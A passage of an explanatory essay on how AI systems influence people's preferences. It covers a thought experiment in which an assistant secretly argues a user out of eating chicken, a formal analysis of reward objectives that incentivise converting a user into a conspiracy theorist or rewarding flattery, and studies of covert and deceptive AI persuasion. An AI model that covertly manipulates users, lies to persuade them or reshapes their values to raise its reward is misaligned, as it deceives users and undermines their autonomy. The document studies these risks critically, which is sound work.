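If she welcomed a change and then regrets it, she may have no complaint about the influence up to that point, but she has withdrawn her permission. There is an exception when she arranged in advance for others to ignore her objections, as the alcoholic did when he gave the clinic his car keys. An arrangement like that should have a time limit and cover only what she agreed to, so that an influencer can't use one careless agreement to dismiss all her later objections.

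The opposite conflict, in which someone objected beforehand and approves afterwards, is more difficult. The judge should ask what reason the person now gives and whether they would have recognised it before. Jonathan can say that phoning while driving was likely to kill him, and he presumably wanted to stay alive all along, so his approval is decent evidence that the warnings helped him. The adoptive father's reason is his love for a child he hadn't met then, so his approval is much weaker evidence that the government should have pressed him to adopt. He still has grounds to complain about its methods, but that doesn't mean anyone should try to undo his love for the child, and taking the child away would be a second wrong.

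An objection beforehand also has limits. A woman can reasonably tell an assistant not to try to change her religion, but she can't require everyone else to keep quiet about religion in case she overhears something persuasive. If she later asks the assistant a factual question about her church's history, it should answer truthfully. Jonathan couldn't forbid road safety warnings either, because the government must also protect other people's lives.

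When nobody asked beforehand, a company with many users can test how well their later approval supports its choice of default. It could assign half of Mary's fellow customers to the cheap plan by default and half to the generous one. If 90 percent of each group approved of their plan, the company shouldn't cite that approval as a reason for either default. If 90 percent approved of one plan and 40 percent of the other, the difference would be some evidence for the more popular default, though some people would still be better off with the other plan.

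### Asking Maya

In version A, if the assistant asked Maya beforehand whether she minded that the article might put her off chicken, she would probably say she wanted to know anyway. After reading it, she is glad she did. Her two answers agree, and she knew about the method both times. An assistant doesn't really need to ask this before every article, because a person's request for one is already good reason to think they are willing to learn what it contains.

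In version B, nobody asked Maya anything. The company could have asked if she would let its feed pick distressing clips because they kept her watching. She might have said no, or had no view. Suppose she now says she is glad to know about poultry farms but wishes she had found out some other way. The judge doesn't have to reach a single verdict. Maya can go on refusing chicken, and the company should change how it chooses her clips, or at least let her turn that method off. If she says she approves of everything, the judge should remember Gretchen and ask whether Maya would have been just as content if the feed had shown her cookery clips and she had kept eating chicken.

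In version C, she would almost certainly have refused if asked whether her assistant could secretly argue against chicken. Suppose she later learns about the instruction and says she is grateful, because she can't bear to think that she used to eat those birds. Her gratitude is a good reason not to talk her back into eating chicken. But it doesn't count as permission, which the person who instructed the assistant never asked for, and he shouldn't use her gratitude to justify doing the same to the next user.

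Averaging over Maya's selves would give a strange result if her belief about the birds stayed the same and she only became more bothered by suffering. If she changes, she eats lentils, which both selves value at 6. If she doesn't change, she eats chicken, which stays at 8. Assuming one scale for both selves, the average is higher if she doesn't change, however the selves are weighted. Pettigrew has a similar character, Cheragh, who knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards until the novel no longer met them. Someone who becomes more sensitive to cruelty, or to bad prose, may be harder to satisfy without having any complaint about the change. If Maya had said beforehand that she would like to become more sensitive to animals, the judge should give that answer more weight than the average.

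## Building a standard into an AI system

A judge can listen to what Maya says before and after a change and decide how much each answer should count. Developers usually have to settle this before anyone uses an AI system, because they train it to maximise an objective. Suppose Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any requests she later makes for unhealthy food, but eventually tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. An assistant trained to satisfy the preferences people start with will refuse, while one trained to satisfy the preferences they end up with will order the food. The second assistant may also have soothed her worries about her health beforehand, because in training this left people more satisfied than constant encouragement to eat well.

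Alice is an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, in which Micah Carroll and four colleagues model this problem and compare eight objectives. They conclude that each one either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use.

### A model of people who change

AI researchers often describe a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system acts, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed formula gives the result a score, called a reward. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, earns the highest total reward on average. Because the formula is fixed, it can't easily represent Alice changing her mind. The researchers therefore use a model with five parts:

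- s is the state of the world, such as what is in Alice's kitchen.
- θ is her state of mind.
- a is the system's action.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world and her state of mind will next be s′ and θ′.
- Rθ(s, a, s′) is the score that someone in state of mind θ gives to an action and its result.

A person in one state of mind can score events that happen while she is in another. Alice on her diet can therefore object to a meal she will want when it arrives.

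θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning what people want can't reliably separate them. The researchers think a change of belief alone shouldn't generally count as a change in what someone wants. But a developer who managed to separate the two would still have to decide, for example, that a system may not earn a higher score by deceiving people.

The model defines influence by comparison with a policy of doing nothing, π₀. A policy π influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the states of mind she goes through:

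P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

An objective creates an incentive to influence people if every policy that maximises it influences them, even as a side effect. For example, if a developer rewarded a system only for acting at random, and random actions happened to change people, the objective would count as creating this incentive.

The definition covers influences of any size, whether or not they are bad. An assistant that tells the commuter about the roadworks influences her, because her beliefs are part of θ.

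### Showing Bob conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him go back to normal. His scores depend on his state of mind.

| Bob's state of mind | Score for showing him conspiracy theories | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

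A developer might choose to maximise Bob's approval as it occurs, scoring each step by the state of mind he is in at the time. The result then depends on the planning horizon, H, which is the number of steps the system takes into account. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

Doing nothing earns 10 per step. Over two steps, exposure earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20, so the system leaves Bob alone. Over three steps, exposure earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, so the system converts him. Recommendation feeds that learn to maximise clicks over a long period have a similar objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

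Even if Bob scored the first exposure at −1,000, the system would still convert him with a horizon of 13 steps or more. So the problem doesn't arise only when he minds the first exposure so little that a few pleasant steps make up for it. His ordinary self could exaggerate further to protect himself, but the conspiracy theorist could exaggerate too, and there would be no natural place to stop.

An AI that maximises approval as it occurs can even act against preferences that never change. Suppose someone rates inaction 5 and influence 0 in an ordinary state of mind, and inaction 25 and influence 20 in an influenced state. He prefers inaction in both states. Over three steps, however, inaction earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing him twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The higher total could show that he is better off in the influenced state only if he uses the same scale in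 both states, which is as doubtful here as it was for Ruth's present and future selves.

### The same numbers with a different story

The paper's appendix explains why letting a person's ordinary self decide, an obvious remedy in Bob's case, can't be a general rule. In its example, Diana is lying on her couch, tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone 10. Once she has exercised, she rates being nudged 100 and being left alone −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

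Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so any formula that uses only these numbers has to treat them the same way. A formula that protects Bob therefore also leaves Diana on the couch. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but would at least hesitate to have it leave Diana alone, perhaps because she agreed to have a trainer or because exercise is good for her. A developer could add facts like these to the model. The researchers accept this but doubt that anyone could include every relevant fact for a system that deals with all sorts of people and subjects.

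Treating a person's state of mind as another part of the world doesn't help either. The researchers prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent any way of scoring whole histories, as long as its states record everything that has happened. A developer can therefore express any answer in this form, but still has to decide which answer to use.

### Holding people to what they wanted first

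Scoring everything by the preferences a person starts with can cause lock-in, where the system holds the person to those preferences, even though changing them can't change the scores. This method would protect Bob if the system started making recommendations to him before he became a conspiracy theorist. If it started afterwards, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and would convert him again if he lost interest. Asking him every month what he wants may not solve this, because as long as the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist, he will keep saying he wants the videos.

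A therapy chatbot could cause the same problem by encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that a patient approved of when he signed up, even if he would later have questioned them. Lock-in can also stop people from trying things they would come to like. The researchers imagine a cooking game in which a player at first enjoys only delivering plates of food, but would enjoy handling onions just as much once he had delivered one. A robot partner designed to satisfy his initial preferences as fully as possible has a reason to keep him away from the onions, even when using one would improve the team's score.

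More surprisingly, the same objective can push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it, and his new self will score every step of this life at −10. An assistant that maximises his initial preferences still encourages him to start writing and then to continue, because the Derek who wanted to be a poet would have approved. It would do so however unhappy the later self became.

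In another example, a system could gain by making a man want more than he did. He drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one less than he aims for, so the system can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. By his original preferences, his score rises from −1 to 0. By his new ones, two units score −5, because he is now worried and still missing his target.

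### Eight objectives compared

| Objective | What it maximises | The idea behind it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Approval at each step, by the person's preferences at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | It rewards making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Approval of everything that happened, by the preferences she ends up with | People judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections don't count, so converting Bob pays even with a horizon of one step |
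| Initial reward | Approval of everything, by the preferences she starts with | The system can't gain by changing the standard | It can cause lock-in, or make Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Approval by the preferences she would have had if the system had done nothing | People should be free to develop as they otherwise would | It gives up on improving on that course, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
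| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time approval, using only policies that don't influence her | Rule out influence first, then please her | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | Approval of the next step only | A system that ignores the future has no reason to reshape it | It can still use clickbait and flattery, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Approval by one set of preferences that the developer considers correct | Some preferences deserve more authority | Someone has to choose them, and the system may still push her away from them |
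| ParetoUD | No single score; it selects policies that are at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences she could come to have | The system should never be worse than nothing | Often only inaction qualifies |

Several familiar methods resemble these objectives under simplifying assumptions. Developers commonly train chatbots by asking people to compare finished answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. This is close to final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them, and it can reward flattery, false confidence or hiding information. The 2022 penalty on recommenders and the path-specific objective both rely partly on natural shifts. Using a person's idealised, fully informed preferences would be privileged reward.

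### Why caution often means doing nothing

Constrained real-time reward is a mathematical version of the ban on changing preferences. It allows a policy only if every state of mind stays exactly as likely as if the system did nothing. Since almost any useful answer changes what someone believes, the rule allows very little. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

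The researchers designed ParetoUD to allow some influence without having to say which kinds are legitimate. It requires a policy to be "unambiguously desirable", which means that for every state of mind θ the person could reach,

expected total Rθ under π ≥ expected total Rθ under π₀

ParetoUD then excludes any policy if another is better according to one set of preferences and no worse according to the others. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could encourage either choice. Taylor would come to prefer whichever job the assistant encouraged, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits either kind of encouragement and doesn't choose between them.

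Bob's case has no such agreement because his ordinary self rejects any exposure, so only inaction meets the standard. A policy fails if the person would reject it in any state of mind that some policy could produce, even one the system would never produce. If an assistant could turn Alice into someone who hated the idea of healthy eating, that possible Alice's objection could stop it from recommending vegetables to the real Alice.

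The requirement also allows some dubious influence. It allows making the man anxious about dehydration, because all his possible selves would rather he drank two units than one. The model's scores apply to actions and their results, so he can't use them to object directly to becoming more anxious. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting people score changes in their own preferences. Bob, too, could then object to becoming a conspiracy theorist as well as to watching the videos.

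### Planning less far ahead

Shortening a system's horizon prevents some influence. With a horizon of two steps, the system left Bob alone. A system that plans two steps ahead can't find a method that takes ten, and its plan may end before the gain from influencing someone makes up for the initial loss. The researchers prove a general version of the Bob result for simple cases where a change in preferences is permanent. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, maximising real-time reward will favour the change once the horizon is long enough, because the initial loss happens only once while the gain continues.

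But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and makes users distrust the feed later, so a feed optimized only for the next click will use it, while one optimized over a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon could also let a feed learn to make its users addicted.

Influence may also earn more than inaction only over a middle range of horizons, and less over shorter or longer ones. Suppose inaction earns 1 at every step, while an influence loses 10 at each of the first two steps, earns 9 at the third, and then earns 1 less at each later step as it wears off, eventually falling below zero. Over five steps, the influence earns a total of 4 and inaction earns 5. Over six steps, the influence leads by 10 to 6, and it stays ahead for horizons of up to fifteen steps. Over sixteen steps, it earns 15 and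 inaction earns 16. A developer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10 would therefore create an incentive to influence.

It can even be unclear how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. It chose only the next video each time, without planning later ones. But if a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of the system's choices, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans for the whole session.

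### What depends on the toy examples

One example is enough to show that an objective can fail, so that conclusion doesn't depend on Bob or Derek being realistic. Some of the general results don't depend on that either. For instance, inaction always passes ParetoUD's test because it can't be worse than itself.

The examples don't show how often real systems fail or how much harm they do. The researchers chose the scores themselves, though they tried to pick ones a real person might give. They also used their own judgment to decide which influences count as failures, so a reader who thinks Derek should follow his ambition even if it makes him miserable would count one fewer. The model also assumes developers know every state of mind a person could reach and what would produce it. The researchers argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since choosing an objective remains difficult even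 with that knowledge.

Inaction is also easier to define in the examples than in practice. For a video feed, someone has to decide which selection of clips counts as inaction. In the clickbait example, the researchers chose ordinary news and admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary.

They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which self matters most. Later proposals are meant to supply some of the judgments missing from the eight objectives.

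### Conditions on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran agree that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They propose that a system maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only in ways that meet certain conditions. Their model separates beliefs from preferences, and what a system does from how its designers present it. A developer can then ask whether the algorithm or the screen layout changed someone.

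Besides the cap on influence, they propose four conditions. A system should avoid setting a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values against one another. If D(t) measures the conflict between them at time t, the condition is

Σₜ γᵗD(t) ≤ ε

where γ can reduce the importance of later conflict and ε is the most that the rule tolerates. In their example, a parent works to support the family, but the long hours start to harm the family. An assistant could help by suggesting shorter hours. It would also reduce the conflict by making the parent care less about the family, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

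Another condition is that the person shouldn't be too dissatisfied when they look back at the end of the period. This has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would look back happily, so a system with this condition also needs the cap on influence.

The condition on beliefs is more useful. It requires that a person's expected error about facts that affect her preferences not increase. The video feed that showed Maya only the worst farms would fail, because it made her estimate less accurate. The condition works only if the developer has reliable evidence about farms. Kanwal and Tran apply it only to factual errors, not to moral disagreements.

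Finally, a system that is unsure what someone wants should keep that person's options open, including the ability to change their mind. For example, an app that knows only which crime novels a man has read would have a reason not to narrow his reading.

None of the conditions requires disclosure. The covert assistant in version C improved Maya's beliefs, and she might be grateful afterwards, so probably only the cap would stop it, and only if its influence was large enough. Kanwal and Tran also leave open how to measure conflict, regret and factual error, and how much of each to allow. They haven't tested the framework, which they describe as a starting point. They sensibly suggest stricter requirements for systems with more influence, so that a brief, impersonal service wouldn't have to meet all of them.

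### Models that keep up with their users

If lock-in comes from using an old record of what someone wants, the natural solution is to keep updating it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this idea at Google DeepMind with a model of a whole population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each person's values, V, move towards those of her neighbours and towards E, the values that best suit current conditions. The assistant has its own estimate of her values, M, which it updates at each step:

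new M = (1 − λ)M + λV

If λ is 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards her current values each time. The assistant also pulls her values back towards this slightly outdated estimate, with strength α, by acting on it.

When conditions change at a steady speed v, her values settle at a fixed distance behind them:

distance = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

Here w is how quickly she learns from her surroundings. Without an assistant, she would be 0.04 behind when v = 0.002 and w = 0.05. With α and λ both at 0.1, the distance doubles to 0.08. Increasing the pull to 0.5 raises the distance to 0.24, but if the assistant also updates five times as fast, the distance falls back to 0.08.

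Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes. People whose assistants influenced them weakly soon adapted, while those whose assistants influenced them strongly stayed badly adapted for much longer. The strongly influenced people also kept using their assistants, because an assistant that shares a person's outdated values still seems to understand that person. If a society's institutions follow its members' values, the institutions will also adapt more slowly when the members do.

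The proposed remedy is for an assistant to pull its user less strongly and update its estimate faster when the user has fallen behind. Both adjustments matter, because in the simulation an assistant that only weakened its pull kept its old estimate and later drew the user back towards it. Updating quickly could make a real system unstable, and the system would also need a substitute for E, which nobody can observe directly.

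A bigger problem is that the model counts adapting to current conditions as an improvement. As the researchers point out, if a society is abandoning human rights, an assistant that holds people to their earlier values may be protecting them. The model also covers only assistants that pull people towards their own past. It leaves out feeds that move people towards whatever keeps them watching, and assistants with secret instructions. An accurate record of Maya's new dislike of chicken wouldn't show whether the assistant had caused it fairly. So far, the only tests of the proposal are calculations and simulations, with no real users.

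### Standards for a role

The remaining proposal is to stop treating preferences as the thing to maximise. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these values may not be comparable on a single scale. They think a reward function can work for a narrow task where people are willing to trade their values off against one another, but that preferences change too much over time and between situations to be the target for a general assistant. They want developers to ask instead what a good assistant does, and more generally what standards suit each system's role in society. They think everyone with a stake in a system should help to agree on its standards.

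This could separate Bob from Diana, which no formula based on their scores could do. A personal trainer's job includes nudging people who would rather stay on the couch, at least if they hired the trainer for that, but a news service's job doesn't include turning readers into conspiracy theorists. A good assistant might remind Alice once of her earlier request and then do as she now asks, unless she had clearly arranged for it to hold firm. A role can also include duties unrelated to how far preferences move. If an assistant is supposed to be open about whom it works for, the one in version C broke that standard when it began covertly arguing against chicken, whatever Maya thinks of the result.

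People have fairly clear expectations of doctors, teachers and librarians, but an AI companion that also sells things and gives medical advice has no obvious human counterpart. Existing roles can also permit too much. Many shops expect their sales staff to make customers want things they didn't come in for, and a company could excuse the same behaviour in its assistant by calling it a salesman. Requiring agreement from everyone affected might prevent this, but those people may not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a research agenda more than a procedure for settling such disputes.

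The closest existing example of a built-in standard is probably the written guidance that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models. According to Tomašev and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 document discusses the trade-off between the predictability of clear rules and the flexibility of judgment, since rigid rules can go wrong in situations nobody foresaw. Their own model suggests that it is risky for a company to write one set of values for everybody. In the model, the values of different communities drifted towards the company's, even when people had little influence on one another. Standards for particular roles could reduce that risk if communities were able to set different ones. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal is a philosophical argument, and they don't test whether role-based standards protect users better than maximising their preferences.

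## Checking what a system in use does to people's values

A developer can adopt a good standard and still release a system that breaks it, so someone has to check what happens once people use the system. Whoever checks needs a written standard. A European law already contains one, and Anthropic and OpenAI have written others for their own models.

### What the written rules forbid

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which lawmakers adopted in 2024, bans a short list of uses of AI. Its clause on manipulation applies only when several conditions hold together:

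- The system uses techniques that work below the level of consciousness, or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

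A neighbouring clause covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It too applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

So the law doesn't forbid changing preferences as such. Version C of the diet case comes closest to a breach, because someone hid the assistant's purpose from Maya. But eating lentils probably did her no significant harm, so the ban probably wouldn't apply. It might well apply to an assistant that covertly talked a diabetic out of taking insulin.

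Anthropic sets a stricter standard in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion, and may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It should treat influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. Version C would fail this standard whether or not the change in diet harmed anyone.

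OpenAI was at first closer to a ban on changing users' preferences. The first draft of its Model Spec, from May 2024, had a rule headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind", though OpenAI still wanted the assistant to correct a user who thought the earth was flat. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI instead forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, for example by manipulating them or concealing relevant facts. The words "of its own" fit version C awkwardly, because the agenda there belonged to whoever instructed the assistant. A checker would also have to consult OpenAI's separate rules on honesty.

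All of these rules restrict ways of causing a change and leave people free to change their minds. Both companies revise their documents, so a checker should record which version applied at the time.

### How much people change anyway

Suppose a company asks its users to choose between chicken and lentils, asks again after they have used its assistant for a month, and many answers have changed. Some would have changed even without the assistant. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much answers vary when nobody is trying to persuade the people answering.

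Participants saw pairs of imaginary patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them and how long they had been waiting. Each session had 60 choices, and people took part in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that participants wouldn't remember them. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

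The simpler of the two main measures is response stability, which applies to each repeated pair:

response stability = times the person gave her usual answer ÷ times she saw the pair

Someone who sees a pair ten times and picks patient A eight times scores 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were more evenly balanced.

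A company that asks each question only twice should expect even more changes than this. If a user gives their less usual answer 10 percent of the time, at random, their two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. At 20 percent, the probability is 0.32. Nearly a third of users could therefore seem to have changed their minds about a difficult question when nothing had influenced them.

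The other measure, model stability, concerns how people decide. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the person's choices from the patients' features. They then applied the models from two sessions to 10,000 new pairs and compared the predictions:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 85 percent of pairs and would agree on 50 percent by chance, the score is (0.85 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. Scores tended to be lower when more time had passed between sessions, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

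Keswani and colleagues then divided people into four groups, according to whether they were above or below the median on each measure.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Model of the person's choices | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the features they considered most important |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also came to rely on fewer features |
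| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Went on using many features, in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Went on using many features, but changed how much each one counted |

These measures can't show why anyone changed. A person who relies on fewer features by the fifth session may have worked out what she cares about, or she may just be tired. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should generally follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but both can produce exactly the same choices. The people in the last group answered faster than the third group, which suggests that they thought less about each choice, but they may still have been reconsidering their values rather than answering carelessly. The researchers conclude that telling these cases apart requires people's reasons as well as their choices.

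The participants were also members of the public judging imaginary cases over a few days, so a company can't simply subtract the 6 to 20 percent from changes in what its users eat or how they vote. It has to measure the ordinary variation in whatever it is studying.

### Covert and open persuasion

Researchers can deal with ordinary variation by assigning people to groups at random. People in every group will waver, so if the groups' averages differ by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from how the researchers treated each group.

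Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the closest experiment to version C, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third group did too, but then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

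The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The outcome was an opinion about policy, so it doesn't show whether people's beliefs or their values had changed.

The covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, while the open one could spend a whole conversation on it, so the experiment doesn't show that secrecy makes persuasion weaker. It does suggest that covert persuasion may be hard in ordinary use, because people mostly talk to chatbots about other things. Maya's assistant had more opportunities, since people discuss food more often than economic policy.

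*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Three of its four studies measured opinions on British policies, on a scale from 0 to 100. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited an AI system to a debater's message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

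The fourth study measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a control conversation, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of the change in opinion didn't last. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. An audit that measured opinions only at the end of a conversation would have greatly overestimated the lasting change.

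### Why a larger effect can be more legitimate

The open conversation in the first experiment had about ten times the effect of the covert campaign, but it is much easier to defend. People could see that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and could discount what it told them. A large effect may also come from giving people good reasons. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as offering reasons that people can inspect and reject.

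Experiments on beliefs illustrate this. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes one in which people talked to an AI about a conspiracy theory. When the AI gave them relevant facts and counterarguments but had no instruction to persuade, their belief fell by 11.6 points. When the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points, which was not detectably different from the effect without the warning. The effect was much weaker when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Most of the change seems to have come from facts, and disclosing the AI's aim did not remove it.

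A large effect can also come from falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the AI to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise or lower belief. A judge who knew only how far people had moved couldn't tell whom the AI had misled. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, so checking what a system tells people can reveal a problem that measuring the size of its effect would miss.

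People may not notice when a persuader makes false claims. In the policy studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of checkable claims a persuader made predicted the persuader's success better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

Disclosure sometimes weakens the effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its influence on opinions about British policies. Before the chat, some participants saw a card showing the chatbot's exact instructions, which may have put them on their guard more than a general warning would have. Or people may defend their political opinions harder than they defend a belief in a conspiracy theory. Either way, a company can't assume that its users would have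 reacted the same way if they had known the chatbot was meant to persuade them.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that research on persuasion by AI usually measures how far people's attitudes move when they have no choice about hearing the message, and leaves out whether they consider the approach legitimate.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

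A company can also study what its users already talk about, without choosing the subject as experimenters do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate and summarise the conversations.

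They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentic to her values, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince him that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure him, without his noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come before the environment. Or, if he values the forest and asks for help with a public comment, it could draft one that misrepresents his position. On this definition, neither changing someone's behaviour nor taking advice is disempowering in itself.

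Transcripts rarely show a person's authentic values, so the researchers mostly measured potential, meaning signs that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

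The researchers also looked for evidence that the potential distortion had actually happened. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote that the words weren't really theirs. The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgments, the kind of change closest to a change in fundamental preferences.

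That zero depends on their rubric, which requires evidence that the user took on a value from the conversation and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. The rubric also lists signs of legitimate development: the user argues back before reaching a view, feels clarity or relief, connects the new view to deeper commitments, or describes it as "I've decided" rather than "you convinced me". If the user changes her values after the AI corrects a factual mistake, that doesn't count as distortion.

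The rubric is sensible about ordinary learning, and version A would rightly pass. But version C would probably pass too, because Maya might have argued with the assistant, felt relieved to stop eating chicken, and connected the decision to a lifelong concern for animals. She had no reason to blame an influence she didn't know about. The wording test is also unreliable, since someone who heard an honest and excellent argument may well say "you convinced me".

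### Users' ratings

A company may not be able to rely on users to give bad ratings to conversations that distort their judgment. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions.

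Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs also scored above average. Those in which users had acted against their values scored well below average, but partly because the researchers identified these cases by looking for regret. Costello and colleagues similarly found in their experiment that people rated the AI as more informative when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it debunked one.

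These ratings don't prove that people prefer distortion. Users who leave ratings may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Some may like direct advice, which is often useful. But the ratings also aren't evidence that an influence was legitimate, and a developer who trains a system on them may encourage the riskier conversations.

### What transcripts leave out

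A transcript of a user's conversation with a system usually doesn't show what she valued beforehand, what she did afterwards, or what she would have come to value without the conversation. Someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their figures for actual distortion as a probable lower limit.

They also analysed each conversation separately. In version C, each reply, read alone, might look like a helpful answer with a fair point about poultry farming. The campaign would be visible only in the pattern over many weeks, or in the instructions that Maya never saw.

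The severity ratings also contain errors. When a person checked 350 of them, taken from 50 conversations, Claude Opus 4.5's ratings matched the person's exactly 74 percent of the time and were within one level 96 percent of the time. That is good enough for comparing subjects but less reliable for counting rare events. After a first screening, the researchers rated about 110,000 conversations in detail and classed roughly 1,140 as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out that the model wrongly gave that rating to 1 percent of the conversations it examined, which would produce about 1,100 mistakes. The screening also misses real cases, and in a separate test it discarded about 12 percent of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential.

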